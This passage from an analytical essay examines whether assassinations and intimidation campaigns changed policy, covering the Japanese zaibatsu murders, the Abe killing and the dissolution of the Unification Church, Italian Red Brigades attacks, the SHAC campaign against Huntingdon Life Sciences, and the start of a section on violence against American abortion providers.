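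The murder probably mattered least for the share sales. *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean* (Morck and Nakamura, 2005), a history of Japanese company ownership, attributes the sales to the need for capital, since military orders were making heavy industry very profitable. Sumitomo, another zaibatsu, floated its chemical, metals and cable companies between 1934 and 1937, although nobody had murdered its head. The sales also left Mitsui firmly in control. In 1943 its own companies still held about 76 per cent of the trading company and 85 per cent of the mining company. The foundation and the family's retirement are harder to explain without the murder. Some of the family argued that the owners should be more visible in a crisis, and Ikeda might well have lost that argument if Dan had still been alive.

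Japanese law at first favoured big business. The Important Industries Law of 1931, passed before the murder, let firms form cartels. If two-thirds of the firms in an industry wanted one, the government could make the rest join. Real restrictions on the zaibatsu families came later, as the military took over the government and prepared the economy for war. Tax changes in 1937 and 1938 made the family partnerships too expensive to keep, and in November 1938 the cabinet took control of dividends. By 1940 officials were drawing up a system of production orders that left shareholders almost no say.

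Dan's murder may have contributed a little to the military's rise. It was part of a wave of assassinations, and after naval officers killed the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932, no party leader headed a government until after the Second World War. The murders did not set off the kind of repression that anarchists had faced in Europe and America. *Japan's Shōwa Restoration Movement* contrasts the treatment of Dan's killers with the execution of the army officers who attempted a coup in 1936. But the war economy would very probably have come without Dan's death, because the army had already seized southern Manchuria in September 1931 against the government's orders, and the depression had discredited both politicians and businessmen.

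Mitsui also kept its power. In 1938 Ikeda became minister of finance and of commerce and industry, and criticism of the zaibatsu died down as the war with China went on. The family regained some influence over the business after Ikeda retired from it. In 1945 Mitsui still held about 9 per cent of the country's corporate assets, more than any other zaibatsu. The American-led occupation then broke up the groups and forced the families to exchange their shares for bonds, which inflation soon made almost worthless.

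An earlier murder had led to a similar reform that did not last. In September 1921 a nationalist killed Yasuda Zenjirō, the founder of a banking zaibatsu, after Yasuda refused to donate money. Yasuda's family hired Yūki Toyotarō from the Bank of Japan. Yūki merged eleven banks into one with outside shareholders, recruited graduates and built a research department of 50 people. The family and its older managers resented him. In 1928 they took away his authority and closed the department, and he left the following year. The Yasudas stayed in management in the 1930s, when other zaibatsu families withdrew.

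### Shinzo Abe and the Unification Church

Abe was neither an industrialist nor the head of the organisation that the state later regulated. He had stepped down as prime minister in 2020 and was campaigning for his party when Tetsuya Yamagami killed him on 8 July 2022. Yamagami blamed the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in South Korea, for ruining his family. The trial court found that his mother had joined in about 1991 and given so much money that she went bankrupt, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *不服無期徒刑判決？* (2026). Yamagami had first meant to attack the church's leaders. But he believed that Abe had influence over the church, and he had seen a video message that Abe sent to a related group. He feared that a former prime minister's support would make the church look respectable.

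Since 1987 a national network of lawyers had represented people who said the church had frightened them into giving money or buying overpriced religious goods, often by telling them that their ancestors were suffering. Victims had won many civil cases. In 2009 the church promised to improve its conduct after police had prosecuted sellers linked to it, but the government took no further action. According to Kansai TV's *安倍元総理銃撃事件 山上被告側が「控訴趣意書」提出*, 98 per cent of the harm that the courts later relied on to dissolve the church was already public by September 2020, through earlier court rulings and other means. Before the killing there was little sign that any government would use this evidence. In 2015, with Abe in office, officials had let the church change its name, which critics thought would help it escape its reputation.

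After the killing, reporters and opposition politicians examined the church's links with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. In September 2022 the party reported that 179 of its 379 members of parliament had some contact with the church or related groups. The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, was losing support and needed to show that his party was breaking with the church. In October he told parliament that only criminal offences could justify dissolving a religious corporation. The next day he reversed this, saying that civil wrongs could also count. The change mattered because the case against the church rested mainly on civil judgments.

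Parliament passed a law on donations on 10 December 2022, five months after the killing. It forbids any corporation or similar organisation to obtain donations by exploiting people's fears about misfortune or by stopping them from leaving. Fundraisers may not ask donors to borrow money or sell their homes to give. Donors can cancel gifts made under this sort of pressure, and dependent relatives can recover some of the money. The government can order an organisation to stop, and anyone who disobeys faces a fine or up to a year in prison. Lawyers for the victims thought the law too weak, partly because it also requires fundraisers not to override a donor's free will but sets no direct penalty for doing so. Still, it addresses the practices the victims had complained about, and it applies well beyond the Unification Church.

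In October 2023 the education ministry asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church, which would end its status as a religious corporation and the tax benefits that came with it, though members could still meet and worship. The court ordered the dissolution in March 2025. The Tokyo High Court upheld the order in March 2026, which allowed the liquidation to begin, and the Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal on 22 June 2026. The Supreme Court called dissolution "necessary and unavoidable" even after considering the effect on believers (Kobe Shimbun, *旧統一教会の解散命令確定 最高裁、特別抗告棄却*, 2026). It found that the church had organised the collection of large donations over many years and seriously harmed the public interest, and that dissolving it did not violate religious freedom (Central News Agency, *前統一教會高額捐款勸募嚴重損害公共利益 日本最高法院判決解散*, 2026). A SETN headline puts the number of victims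 at more than 1,500 (*高額捐款受害逾1500人 日本最高法院解散前統一教會*, 2026). The liquidation, meant to pay compensation, was still under way when the order became final.

The killing clearly set the political agenda. It revealed hardly anything new about the church's fundraising, but it made it politically damaging to ignore what the courts had already found. The lawyers had decades of evidence and knew what they wanted changed, the existing law on religious corporations allowed for dissolution, and the ruling party urgently needed to disown its ties to the church. Without these conditions, public anger might have faded before it led to a law or a court case.

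Abe's death may also have contributed partly by removing someone who might have persuaded Kishida to go more slowly. Abe had led the largest faction in the ruling party, and some of its members had close links with the church. But he would have had no reason to intervene unless the church was already in political trouble, and before July 2022 it was not. It therefore seems very likely that without the killing, the donations law would have come much later, if at all. The killing's effect on the dissolution is slightly less certain, because the courts had to judge the evidence for themselves, but the ministry would probably not have brought the case without it.

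In January 2026 the trial court sentenced Yamagami to life in prison, finding that Abe had done nothing to bring about the attack and that Yamagami's upbringing had not greatly influenced it. His lawyers filed their grounds of appeal on 1 October, arguing that the sentence should take more account of Abe's links with the church. They briefed reporters on the appeal on 25 November, according to the journalist Eito Suzuki's *安倍晋三元首相銃撃事件の控訴戦略は？* (2026), and the Osaka High Court had not yet ruled.

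### The attacks on Fiat managers

The Red Brigades, a Marxist group founded in 1970, hoped to start a revolution in the factories of northern Italy. In December 1973 they kidnapped Ettore Amerio, a personnel manager at Fiat in Turin, and held him for eight days. Over the next few years they and other armed groups wounded Fiat managers and foremen. In September 1979 a group called Prima Linea (Front Line) killed Carlo Ghiglieno, a senior planner at the company.

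Italian workers made large gains in the 1970s, but the most important came before most of these attacks. Parliament passed the Workers' Statute in May 1970, after the mass strikes of 1969. It protected union activity, and its Article 18 let courts order larger employers to reinstate workers they had unfairly dismissed. In January 1975 unions and employers agreed on a more generous version of the *scala mobile*, which raised wages automatically as prices rose. Fear may have made some foremen at Fiat less willing to enforce discipline, but strong unions and frequent strikes had the same effect, so the influence of the attacks is hard to isolate.

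By the end of the 1970s the violence was hurting the unions. In January 1979 the Red Brigades killed Guido Rossa, a Communist trade unionist at a Genoa steelworks who had reported a colleague for spreading the group's propaganda. Enormous crowds of workers came to his funeral. In October, less than three weeks after Ghiglieno's murder, Fiat dismissed 61 workers, accusing them of violence and intimidation in its plants, and the unions found it awkward to defend them.

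A year later Fiat announced more than 14,000 redundancies, and the unions went on strike for 35 days. On 14 October 1980 tens of thousands of foremen, office staff and other employees marched through Turin to demand an end to the strike, and the unions soon settled largely on the company's terms. Foremen had been among the targets of the attacks, which may partly explain why so many of them marched. But Fiat was losing money and selling fewer cars, and it would probably have cut jobs even without the attacks.

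### Tarantelli, D'Antona and Biagi

The economist Ezio Tarantelli advised the CISL, one of Italy's three main union confederations. He wanted to slow inflation by fixing the automatic wage increases in advance, and argued that workers would not lose out because prices would rise more slowly too. In February 1984 the government of Bettino Craxi cut the increases by decree. The CISL and the UIL supported the cut, but the Communist majority in the third and largest confederation, the CGIL, opposed it. The Red Brigades murdered Tarantelli on 27 March 1985. They left a long document attacking his advice to the CISL on the cut, according to Sempre per la verità's *Ezio Tarantelli*, a page on an Italian memorial site.

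In June 1985, less than three months after the murder, Italians voted on whether to restore the lost increases and rejected doing so by about 54 to 46 per cent. Sympathy for Tarantelli may have moved some voters, but the parties had been fighting over the decree for more than a year, and no good evidence shows that the murder decided the result. Italy's main employers' confederation then said it would withdraw from the wage-indexing agreement, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Italians reject referendum on wage indexing, back Craxi's effort to cut inflation* (1985).

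The government, unions and employers abolished the automatic increases in July 1992. L'Unità (1994), a left-wing newspaper, described this as the extreme result of a process that had begun in the 1980s. Tarantelli had never wanted to go that far. *27 marzo 1985*, an article in his memory in Bollettino ADAPT, stresses that he meant only to set the increases in advance. His reform outlasted him, but policy later went well beyond it for reasons that had little to do with his death.

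Massimo D'Antona was a labour lawyer who worked for the CGIL and advised the labour minister in a centre-left government. He had helped write laws on public employment and the text of a pact on jobs that the government, unions and employers signed in December 1998. A revived Red Brigades killed him in Rome on 20 May 1999. In a statement quoted in Eurofound's *Trade unions targeted by terrorists* (1999), they called him the "pivot between the government and the confederal unions". They also denounced the unions, and the CGIL in particular, as traitors to the working class. Workers across the country stopped work for 15 minutes during his official commemoration.

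Only some of the reforms D'Antona worked on became law. The public employment laws were already in force when he was killed and remained so. In April 2000 parliament changed the rules on strikes in public services, another subject he had worked on. But it never passed the bill on union representation in private companies that it was considering when he died. Employers opposed the bill, and parliament's term ended in 2001. D'Antona had helped to draft the bill, and the government that had employed him was still in power, so the bill's failure suggests that sympathy for a murdered adviser does not reliably get a reform passed.

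Marco Biagi had a similar role under both centre-left governments and Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government. He helped write an October 2001 White Paper that proposed making Italian employment more flexible. Unions were angriest about a plan to weaken Article 18 by giving some unfairly dismissed workers money instead of their jobs back. Biagi may not have written that plan and had suggested compromises, according to Eurofound's *Marco Biagi, government labour law consultant, murdered* (2002). He had received threats, but the authorities withdrew his police escort some months before the Red Brigades killed him in Bologna on 19 March 2002. The group cited the reforms as its reason.

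Parliament passed the main reform in February 2003 as Law 30, which people soon called the Biagi law. The law and a later decree gave employers more kinds of temporary and part-time contract and widened the role of private employment agencies. Biagi's death probably made the law harder to criticise, and the shock may have encouraged the CISL and UIL to reach a separate agreement with the government in July 2002.

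The case that the law would have passed anyway is stronger. The government had sent the bill to parliament in November 2001, four months before the murder, and had comfortable majorities in both houses. The CISL and UIL had signed agreements without the CGIL before, including one in Milan in 2000 that Biagi had helped draft. Opposition also continued after his death. The unions condemned the murder and struck in protest at it, then held a general strike against the reform in April, as Lucia Graves reported in Personnel Today. The government moved the most disputed part of the package, the change to Article 18, into a separate bill, which never became law. That change should have had a better chance if the murder had ended resistance to the reform.

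The murders also did not deter experts from the work. Biagi continued after D'Antona's death, although he had D'Antona's ministerial role and a similar reputation as a reformer (Tiraboschi 2003). His colleague Tiraboschi then helped write the detailed rules under the Biagi law. Some less prominent advisers may have turned such jobs down, but there would be little record of it. Parliament weakened Article 18 only in 2012, during a debt crisis and under a different government.

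## Attacks on animal research in Britain and the United States

Animal rights activists in Britain and the United States targeted the bankers, insurers and stockbrokers who dealt with a single laboratory company, Huntingdon Life Sciences. These people had little reason to take risks for Huntingdon, and were easier to frighten than the Italian experts who kept advising ministers despite the Red Brigades. Well over a hundred firms cut their ties with the company. It survived, partly because the British government became its banker and insurer, and both countries passed laws to protect the industry. The rules on animal experiments also grew stricter over the same decades, and both governments announced plans in 2025 to replace many of the tests, but there is little sign that the attacks caused these changes.

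### The campaign against Huntingdon

Huntingdon tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies, at two sites in eastern England and one in New Jersey. Regulators required much of this work before a product could go on sale. In 1999 a group called Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) set out to close the company. The group had a website and newsletters but no formal membership or officers. In the High Court judgment *HLS v. SHAC*, Holland (2007) found that the campaign included lawful protest but also much that was seriously unlawful. Crowds besieged the main site, protesters went to employees' homes to intimidate them, and in 2001 attackers beat the managing director, Brian Cass. Courts convicted many people.

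Earlier campaigns had closed two small British businesses that bred beagles and cats for laboratories. Huntingdon was much bigger, so SHAC concentrated on the firms Huntingdon depended on, and then on firms that dealt with those firms. John Lewis, an FBI official, testified that this worked because a supplier lost little by dropping Huntingdon, while keeping it as a customer could expose staff and their families to harassment or worse (US Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Eco-terrorism Specifically Examining Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty ("SHAC")*, 2008). In the autumn of 2005, for example, the New York firm Carr Securities began trading in the shares of Huntingdon's parent company. Vandals damaged a yacht club that they linked to Carr's executives, and Carr withdrew three days later.

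Lewis told the senators in October 2005 that SHAC had forced well over 100 companies to cut their ties, including Citibank, Merck and Johnson & Johnson. Nasser, a Lancashire detective, gave higher figures in *An Animal Rights Campaign* (2006), with more than 50 companies in 2003 and more than 100 in each of the next two years. Neither man explained how he had counted, and Nasser was applying for a policing award, so he had some reason to make the problem look large. Some of the companies may also have had commercial reasons to leave. Even the lower figure is large for a campaign that Nasser estimated relied on 50 to 100 committed activists.

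In February 2001 Huntingdon was close to receivership. Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntingdon faces receivership as protesters target financial backers* (2001) reported that the company had postponed talks with American investors because of the protests and needed the Royal Bank of Scotland to wait for repayment of a £22.6 million loan. Huntingdon found new funding, but no commercial bank in Britain would handle its accounts.

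The Department of Trade and Industry therefore took over Huntingdon's banking. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that activists had intimidated bank staff (Hansard, 2001). Her department gave Huntingdon no overdraft and charged it for the direct costs. She said the government did not mean to become a "supplier of last resort" for any company in temporary difficulty. A Treasury minister said the money went through the department's own accounts at the Bank of England, which did not take Huntingdon as a customer (Hansard, 2001).

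Huntingdon's insurance broker, Marsh, then withdrew after demonstrations outside its offices. In December 2002 Hewitt announced that her department was insuring the company worldwide from its own resources (Hansard, 2002). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* described this as the first time the government had insured a commercial business, apart from terrorism cover. Huntingdon again paid the costs, according to Hansard (2003), though the department accepted that it might have to meet future claims.

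In September 2005 New York Stock Exchange officials told executives of Huntingdon's parent company, Life Sciences Research, that its listing was off. The executives were having breakfast at the exchange before the company's first day of trading. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Delays Listing for Target of Activists* reported that the officials gave no reason. The exchange's lawyer later apologised for the timing but said confidentiality rules prevented him from explaining the decision, according to India Environment Portal's *New York stock exchange says still reviewing life sciences listing* (2005). Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the Senate hearing, blamed threats from SHAC. About fifteen months later the exchange's electronic market, NYSE Arca, listed the company. First Things' *Huntingdon Life Sciences Listed on NYSE* suggested that a new federal law had emboldened the exchange, but this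 was a guess by a writer who strongly opposed the activists.

Huntingdon still employed about 1,100 people in Britain in March 2007. SHAC ended its campaign in 2014. The following year Huntingdon, by then combined with another company, took the name Envigo.

### Where intimidation worked

The campaign did less well against companies that acted together. In 2003 SHAC began targeting Japanese companies, which it believed provided a fifth of Huntingdon's business. Two of its targets were Lancashire subsidiaries of Asahi Glass. The companies were competitors, but they agreed that none would give in. They shared the legal costs and obtained a High Court injunction that October, which let police arrest protesters who broke its terms. Nasser reports that incidents in Lancashire had fallen by 83 per cent by March 2005.

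Smaller and more isolated targets were more likely to give up. In August 2005 a Staffordshire family announced that it would stop breeding guinea pigs for laboratories, after years of attacks that included the theft of a relative's body from a churchyard. In January 2004 Cambridge University abandoned plans for a primate research centre, citing rising costs, including security. Oxford University's contractor withdrew from building a new animal laboratory that July, and work stopped for more than a year. But the university found another contractor, whose name it kept secret, and the laboratory opened in 2008.

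Fear also led some scientists to change their work, as it led some American doctors to stop providing abortions. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told activists that he was giving up his experiments on monkeys and asked them to leave his family alone. Activists had harassed him at home, and somebody had recently tried to attack a colleague's house. Ringach later defended animal research in public.

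The fertility specialist Robert Winston told the House of Lords in February 2026 that he had received repeated death threats and that colleagues had suffered fires at their homes. His speech appears in Hansard's *Public Order Act 2023 (Interference With Use or Operation…) Regulations 2025* (2026). Winston continued his research for 50 years, but he said that some people gave theirs up, mainly because they feared for their reputations. Nobody has a reliable count of the scientists who changed subject or the students who were deterred from entering the field, because neither group leaves a record.

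These losses did not shrink animal research as a whole. The number of procedures on animals in British laboratories rose from about 2.6 million in 2001 to more than 4 million in 2013, mainly because laboratories were breeding more genetically modified mice. The number rose through the worst years of the violence and fell only later.

### The British law of 2005

British law already punished most of what the attackers did. Blackmail and criminal damage were old offences, and parliament had outlawed harassment in 1997. In 2001 it also gave police the power to order away people who were harassing someone at home.

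According to *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* (Mills, 2012), the government took the problem seriously only when large companies threatened to leave. Mills, who had worked in a national police unit, thinks ministers had been content to treat the targeting of small breeders as protest. In 2004 the heads of the main Japanese drug companies in Britain complained about visits to their employees' homes and warned that they might move their business elsewhere. Nasser reports similar warnings from GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca. The violence therefore influenced the law largely through the companies, which could tell ministers what Britain would lose if they left.

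Sections 145 to 149 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* dealt with SHAC's method of attacking a company through its suppliers. Under section 145, a person who intends to harm an animal research organisation may not commit or threaten an unlawful act to make somebody else break, end or refuse a contract. The unlawful act can be a crime, or a civil wrong that causes loss.

Suppose protesters threaten to disrupt a cleaning company's business by occupying its office unless it stops cleaning a laboratory. Threatening to trespass is not normally a crime, and the company would usually have to go to a civil court. Section 145 made such a threat punishable by up to five years in prison. The protesters could still write to the company and urge it to drop the contract, because the section exempts acts whose only wrong is persuading someone to break a contract.

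Section 146 prohibits threats against people because of their connection with animal research. It covers employees, students, landlords, investors, customers, suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers, along with the relatives and friends of all these people. Neither section applies to industrial disputes, and prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Section 149 lets a minister extend the same protection to another kind of organisation, but only after a series of similar attacks on it.

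The new offences were only one reason for the fall in attacks. In 2007 Holland credited the passage of time, the court injunctions, the 1997 harassment law and the 2005 Act, without saying which mattered most. Nasser's figures for Lancashire show a steep fall before the Act came into force. The longest sentences, which did not depend on the Act, came in January 2009, when a court jailed seven SHAC organisers for four to eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail.

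Even if the crackdown was necessary, it harmed lawful protesters. Mills concludes that police brought the violence under control but sometimes used their powers disproportionately, partly because the official label "domestic extremism" covered peaceful activists as well as criminals. He also thinks some attackers moved on to easier targets in continental Europe.

Holland's injunction could restrict people who had done nothing wrong. It bound SHAC and anyone acting in concert with it, and set up exclusion zones around Huntingdon's sites and within 50 yards of employees' homes. At the main site it allowed up to 30 people to hold a weekly demonstration, with one megaphone for one hour. A witness from Uncaged, a separate group committed to peaceful protest, told the court that its members might want to demonstrate outside Huntingdon. Holland thought the order would arguably bind them too if they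 did so inside an exclusion zone. Otherwise, he reasoned, SHAC's supporters could escape it by claiming to belong to another group. But he insisted that the starting point was SHAC's right to protest lawfully, and he relaxed several terms of the earlier order.

### The American laws of 1992 and 2006

The US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act in 1992, after a series of raids on laboratories and before SHAC existed. The act made it a federal crime to cause "physical disruption" to a business or institution that used animals by stealing or damaging its property. The maximum sentence for property damage was one year until Congress raised it to three in 2002.

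In May 2004 federal agents arrested seven people under this law. The indictment charged them and the American branch of SHAC with trying to drive Huntingdon out of business, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's report *Panel* (2004). In March 2006 a jury convicted the organisation and six of the seven, and a judge sentenced the convicted activists to between one and six years in prison.

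Meanwhile the Justice Department was asking for a stronger law. Barry Sabin, one of its counter-terrorism officials, told the Senate hearing in 2005 that the 1992 Act's phrase "physical disruption" sounded too narrow, that the Act did not clearly cover harassment of individuals, and that it left out some of SHAC's targets. Prosecutors had once used extortion law against such campaigns, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003, in a case about abortion protesters, that extortion required the offender to obtain property from the victim.

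Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey condemned the violence but doubted whether the new bill was necessary. He asked why ordinary criminal law did not already cover threats and harassment. Sabin admitted that existing law gave some protection, and that prosecutors had brought interstate stalking charges in the SHAC case. When Lautenberg asked whether the bill would apply to a boycott that lowered a company's share price, Sabin said this would depend on the facts, though the Constitution might protect the boycott.

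Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006 without a recorded vote in either house. The act replaced "physical disruption" with the broader phrase "damaging or interfering with" an animal enterprise. It also protected people and companies connected with one, and made it a crime to put such people in reasonable fear of death or serious injury through threats, vandalism or harassment. The maximum sentence rises with the economic damage, from one year to twenty, and to life if somebody dies.

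Civil-liberties groups feared that this could brand people as terrorists for protests that merely cost a company money. The Act does, however, exempt peaceful picketing and other speech protected by the First Amendment, and it excludes losses caused by lawful boycotts. Courts have mostly rejected challenges to it. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Boston dismissed a challenge by activists because they had no good reason to fear prosecution. In 2017 another in Chicago upheld the Act in a case against two men who had released mink from a fur farm. But in 2010 a federal judge threw out charges against four California protesters because the indictment did not say clearly enough what they were accused of doing.

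SHAC's attacks clearly led to the 2006 Act. Inhofe announced a bill at the hearing on the group, and Sabin's list of gaps described the group's tactics. Penalties were already getting tougher, however, and the jury's verdict in March 2006 showed that prosecutors could win without the new law. The campaign probably made the Act broader and led Congress to pass it sooner.

### The regulations of 2026

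Nearly twenty years later, with SHAC gone, Britain extended another law to protect the industry. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure", which at first meant mainly transport and energy. Since 12 February 2026 the term has included life sciences sites in England and Wales. These are places whose main purpose is drug research or manufacturing, and places used for licensed animal research (Magee and Newbrook, 2026, *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*). Interference means preventing a site from operating as intended or significantly delaying its operation. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

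The policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave the government's reasons to a House of Commons committee in December 2025. Hansard's *Draft Public Order Act 2023 (Interference With Use or Operation…) Regulations 2025* (2025) records her saying that recent protests had disrupted supply chains and threatened the country's ability to produce vaccines in a pandemic. Drug companies had told the government that protests were stopping some of them from working properly. According to the official memorandum, quoted in Lincolnshire County Council's *Public Order Act 2023* (2026), police thought their existing powers were inadequate, and ministers had consulted only informally because the threat was urgent.

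The best-known recent protest is a long-running camp outside MBR Acres, a Cambridgeshire company that breeds beagles for laboratories. The veterinary surgeon Lord Trees told the House of Lords that activists had painted the homes of animal care staff and damaged vehicles.

The Bishop of Manchester pointed out that the worst acts peers had described, including death threats, were already crimes. The regulations therefore mattered only for conduct that had previously been legal. A Conservative MP asked Jones for an example of a protest that the new offence would cover and existing law would not. She did not give one, and said only that interfering with these sites would now be a crime in itself.

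Others objected to calling a laboratory national infrastructure. The Labour MP Kerry McCarthy did not think the country would "grind to a halt" if protesters occasionally delayed a delivery of beagles. Lord Kerr, a supporter of animal research, said parliament had not discussed laboratories when it passed the 2023 Act. Human Rights Watch's *UK Government Seeks to Restrict Protests, Including Some Against Pharmaceutical Companies* warned that vague wording might allow police to arrest people for small, peaceful gatherings.

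The former science minister Lord Willetts gave perhaps the best reply. International standards often require a company to test a drug on a rodent and another kind of animal before people take it. Very few British sites supply those animals, so losing a few could delay medicines across the country. Magee and Newbrook, writing for a group that represents the research sector, add that human rights law still protects peaceful protest. Both replies support protecting some sites, but neither explains why the definition had to cover every licensed laboratory, whatever its work. Jones put the number of places licensed for animal testing at 135.

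The committee approved the regulations by ten votes to two. The full House of Commons approved them in January, with 110 members voting against, including 26 Labour MPs. In February the Lords defeated a motion to reject them.

Speakers in parliament repeatedly mentioned the attacks of the early 2000s, though the government did not give them as its reason for the regulations. Winston's speech describing the threats against him was among the most forceful in favour of the regulations. Memories of the violence probably made it easier to win support for restricting a newer generation of protesters, most of whom had no part in it.

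Police had arrested two people outside MBR Acres under the new offence by the time campaigners went to court, according to the law firm Bates Wells. Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations* reports that the charity Animal Aid has permission to challenge the regulations on two grounds. The charity argues that parliament meant the list to cover only infrastructure essential to national life, and that ministers acted unlawfully by consulting the industry but not the animal rights groups the change would affect. The High Court has also allowed a separate claim by Lawyers for Animals and a campaigner from the camp to proceed, calling it "arguable and, in any event, a matter of public interest". Neither case appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026.

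### Rules on the experiments themselves

Britain has regulated animal experiments since 1876. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 set up the present system, under which the place, the project and the researcher each need a licence. Officials weigh the likely harm to the animals against the benefit of the project and refuse permission if the researcher could use another method.

In the years before the 1986 Act, vets, scientists and moderate welfare campaigners had put forward detailed proposals, and European governments were negotiating a convention on animal experiments. Militants had also raided laboratories and sent letter bombs to politicians, so ministers may have been glad to show that lawful reform could succeed. But the Act came much closer to what the reformers wanted than to what the militants wanted. Groups that wanted to abolish animal experiments opposed it because it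 continued to license them.

The violence may have held back a later reform by giving the life sciences industry a respectable reason to resist scrutiny. McCarthy recalled that the Labour Party promised a royal commission on animal experiments before the 1997 election but never set one up. She said the industry blocked it, arguing that more openness would put scientists in danger. She was speaking from memory and had long campaigned against most animal testing.

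The attacks more plausibly influenced the government's agenda a few years later. In 2002 a Lords committee recommended a national centre to develop alternatives to animal tests, and the government opened one in 2004, while the campaign against Huntingdon was near its height. Ministers had an obvious reason to show concern for animals as they prepared to punish the activists. But the centre's aims, known as the three Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement), came from a book that two British scientists had published in 1959. The attacks may have helped the centre get funded a little sooner.

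The European Union's 2010 directive made replacing animals in research its final goal, to be reached as soon as science allowed. The European Parliament had asked for new rules in 2002, and countries had applied the old European rules, from 1986, in very different ways. The directive requires advance approval for projects and tightly restricts experiments on great apes. It applied from 2013, and Britain changed its own 1986 Act to match. The directive also requires public summaries of research projects, which must not name the institution or its staff. The ban on names, which may reflect fear of attacks, protects researchers but leaves the public less informed.

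In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. These drugs often act so specifically on human targets that tests on other species are a poor guide to their effects. Companies can instead use computer models, or small structures grown from human cells that behave somewhat like organs. Congress had allowed these alternatives in 2022 by ending a legal requirement for animal tests that dated from 1938, after lobbying by animal welfare groups and companies that sold the alternatives.

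Britain published its own strategy in November 2025, with £75 million to develop alternatives to animal testing. It aims to stop some animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to reduce certain drug studies on dogs and monkeys by 2030. Ministers said they could go only as fast as science allowed. The strategy sets no date for ending all tests on dogs, as the Labour MP Irene Campbell complained.

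### Science, cost, campaigning or violence

Scientific advances best explain the timing of the 2025 plans. The goal of replacing animals is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time researchers had few alternatives. The British science minister, Lord Vallance, credited artificial intelligence, genomics and new ways of growing human cells. The plans also move fastest where regulators already trust an alternative to animal tests, as they do for skin irritation.

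Doubts about animal tests strengthened the case for change. More than 90 per cent of drugs that pass animal tests fail in humans, a figure campaigners often cite. Many of these drugs fail for reasons no safety test on animals could have revealed, but the high failure rate still gives drug companies a commercial reason to want better methods. The price of laboratory monkeys also rose several-fold after China stopped exporting them in 2020, and the FDA cited cost as a reason for its plan.

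Lawful campaigning helps explain why governments took up alternatives to animal testing. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to work towards phasing out animal testing. Earlier pressure from campaigners and consumers helped end cosmetics testing on animals in Britain in 1998, before SHAC existed, and later throughout the European Union. Cosmetics testing was an easier target than medicines testing because it had smaller benefits for people.

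By contrast, the violence in Britain peaked around 2004 and had largely ended years before the plans of 2025. Huntingdon's suppliers could drop the company, but its customers still needed animal data to get their products approved, so another laboratory would have done the tests if Huntingdon had closed. The attackers did nothing to change the approval requirements. Ministers in 2025 plainly saw helping animals and protecting laboratories as compatible, since they sent the new protest regulations to parliament sixteen days after publishing the strategy.

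The history of openness gives more support to the view that the attacks hindered reform than to the view that they helped indirectly, by making moderate campaigners look more reasonable. British research institutions had long kept their animal work quiet, partly for fear of attack. Dozens of them signed a voluntary agreement to speak more openly about it only in 2014, when the danger had greatly diminished. Section 24 of the 1986 Act still restricted what officials could tell the public. *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around animal experiments is unlawful* (Price, 2026) reports that three judges ruled in August 2026 that the secrecy surrounding animal experiments was unlawful, in a case brought by the campaign group Cruelty Free International.

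## Attacks on abortion providers in the United States

Economists found that the abortion rate fell by 8 or 9 per cent in American counties where clinics were attacked, and most of the women affected seem to have gone to a nearby clinic instead. Congress responded to the violence and to mass blockades by passing a law that protected clinics. Nearly thirty years later, the Supreme Court let states ban abortion, as the attackers had wanted, but elections, lawsuits and judicial appointments explain that decision much better than the attacks do.

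### The scale of the violence

In January 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. The first recorded attack on a provider, an arson in Oregon, came three years later. The National Abortion Federation's *2024 Violence & Disruption Report* counts 11 murders, 26 attempted murders, 42 bombings and 203 arsons from 1977 to 2024. The federation, which represents providers, thinks it undercounts lesser incidents because many clinics do not report them.

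*Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010), the main economic study of the attacks' effects, reports that attacks peaked in 1984, 1992 and 1998. About 14 per cent of counties with an abortion provider suffered at least one serious attack, and roughly half of those suffered only one.

The first killing was on 10 March 1993, when an anti-abortion protester murdered David Gunn, a doctor, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. That August another attacker wounded George Tiller, a doctor in Wichita, Kansas. Attackers killed four people at clinics in Florida and Massachusetts in 1994, and a police officer and a doctor in 1998. A man who opposed abortion murdered Tiller in May 2009, and in 2015 a gunman killed three people at a clinic in Colorado.

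Blockades were much more common than attacks. Operation Rescue, founded in 1988, organised crowds to sit in front of clinic doors until the police removed them. In the summer of 1991 it blockaded three clinics in Wichita for six weeks. Police have made nearly 34,000 arrests at blockades since 1977. Most of those arrested had not hurt anyone, and the larger anti-abortion movement relied on lobbying, voting and lawful protest.

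### The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act

Legislators began passing laws to protect clinics before anyone killed a doctor. Wisconsin passed the first state law in 1985, and Maryland, Oregon, Nevada and Kansas followed by 1992, according to Lin's list in *Anthrax Threats, Continued Violence Prompt Renewed Attention to Clinic, Client Protection*. Clinics had also used an 1871 civil rights law aimed at the Ku Klux Klan to persuade federal judges to stop blockades. The Supreme Court ended this practice in January 1993, when it held in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* that the law did not cover women seeking abortions.

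In February, Representatives Charles Schumer and Constance Morella introduced a bill to fill the gap, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Gunn was murdered the following month. An encyclopedia entry, *Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (1994)*, calls the murder the "final impetus that made FACE inevitable".

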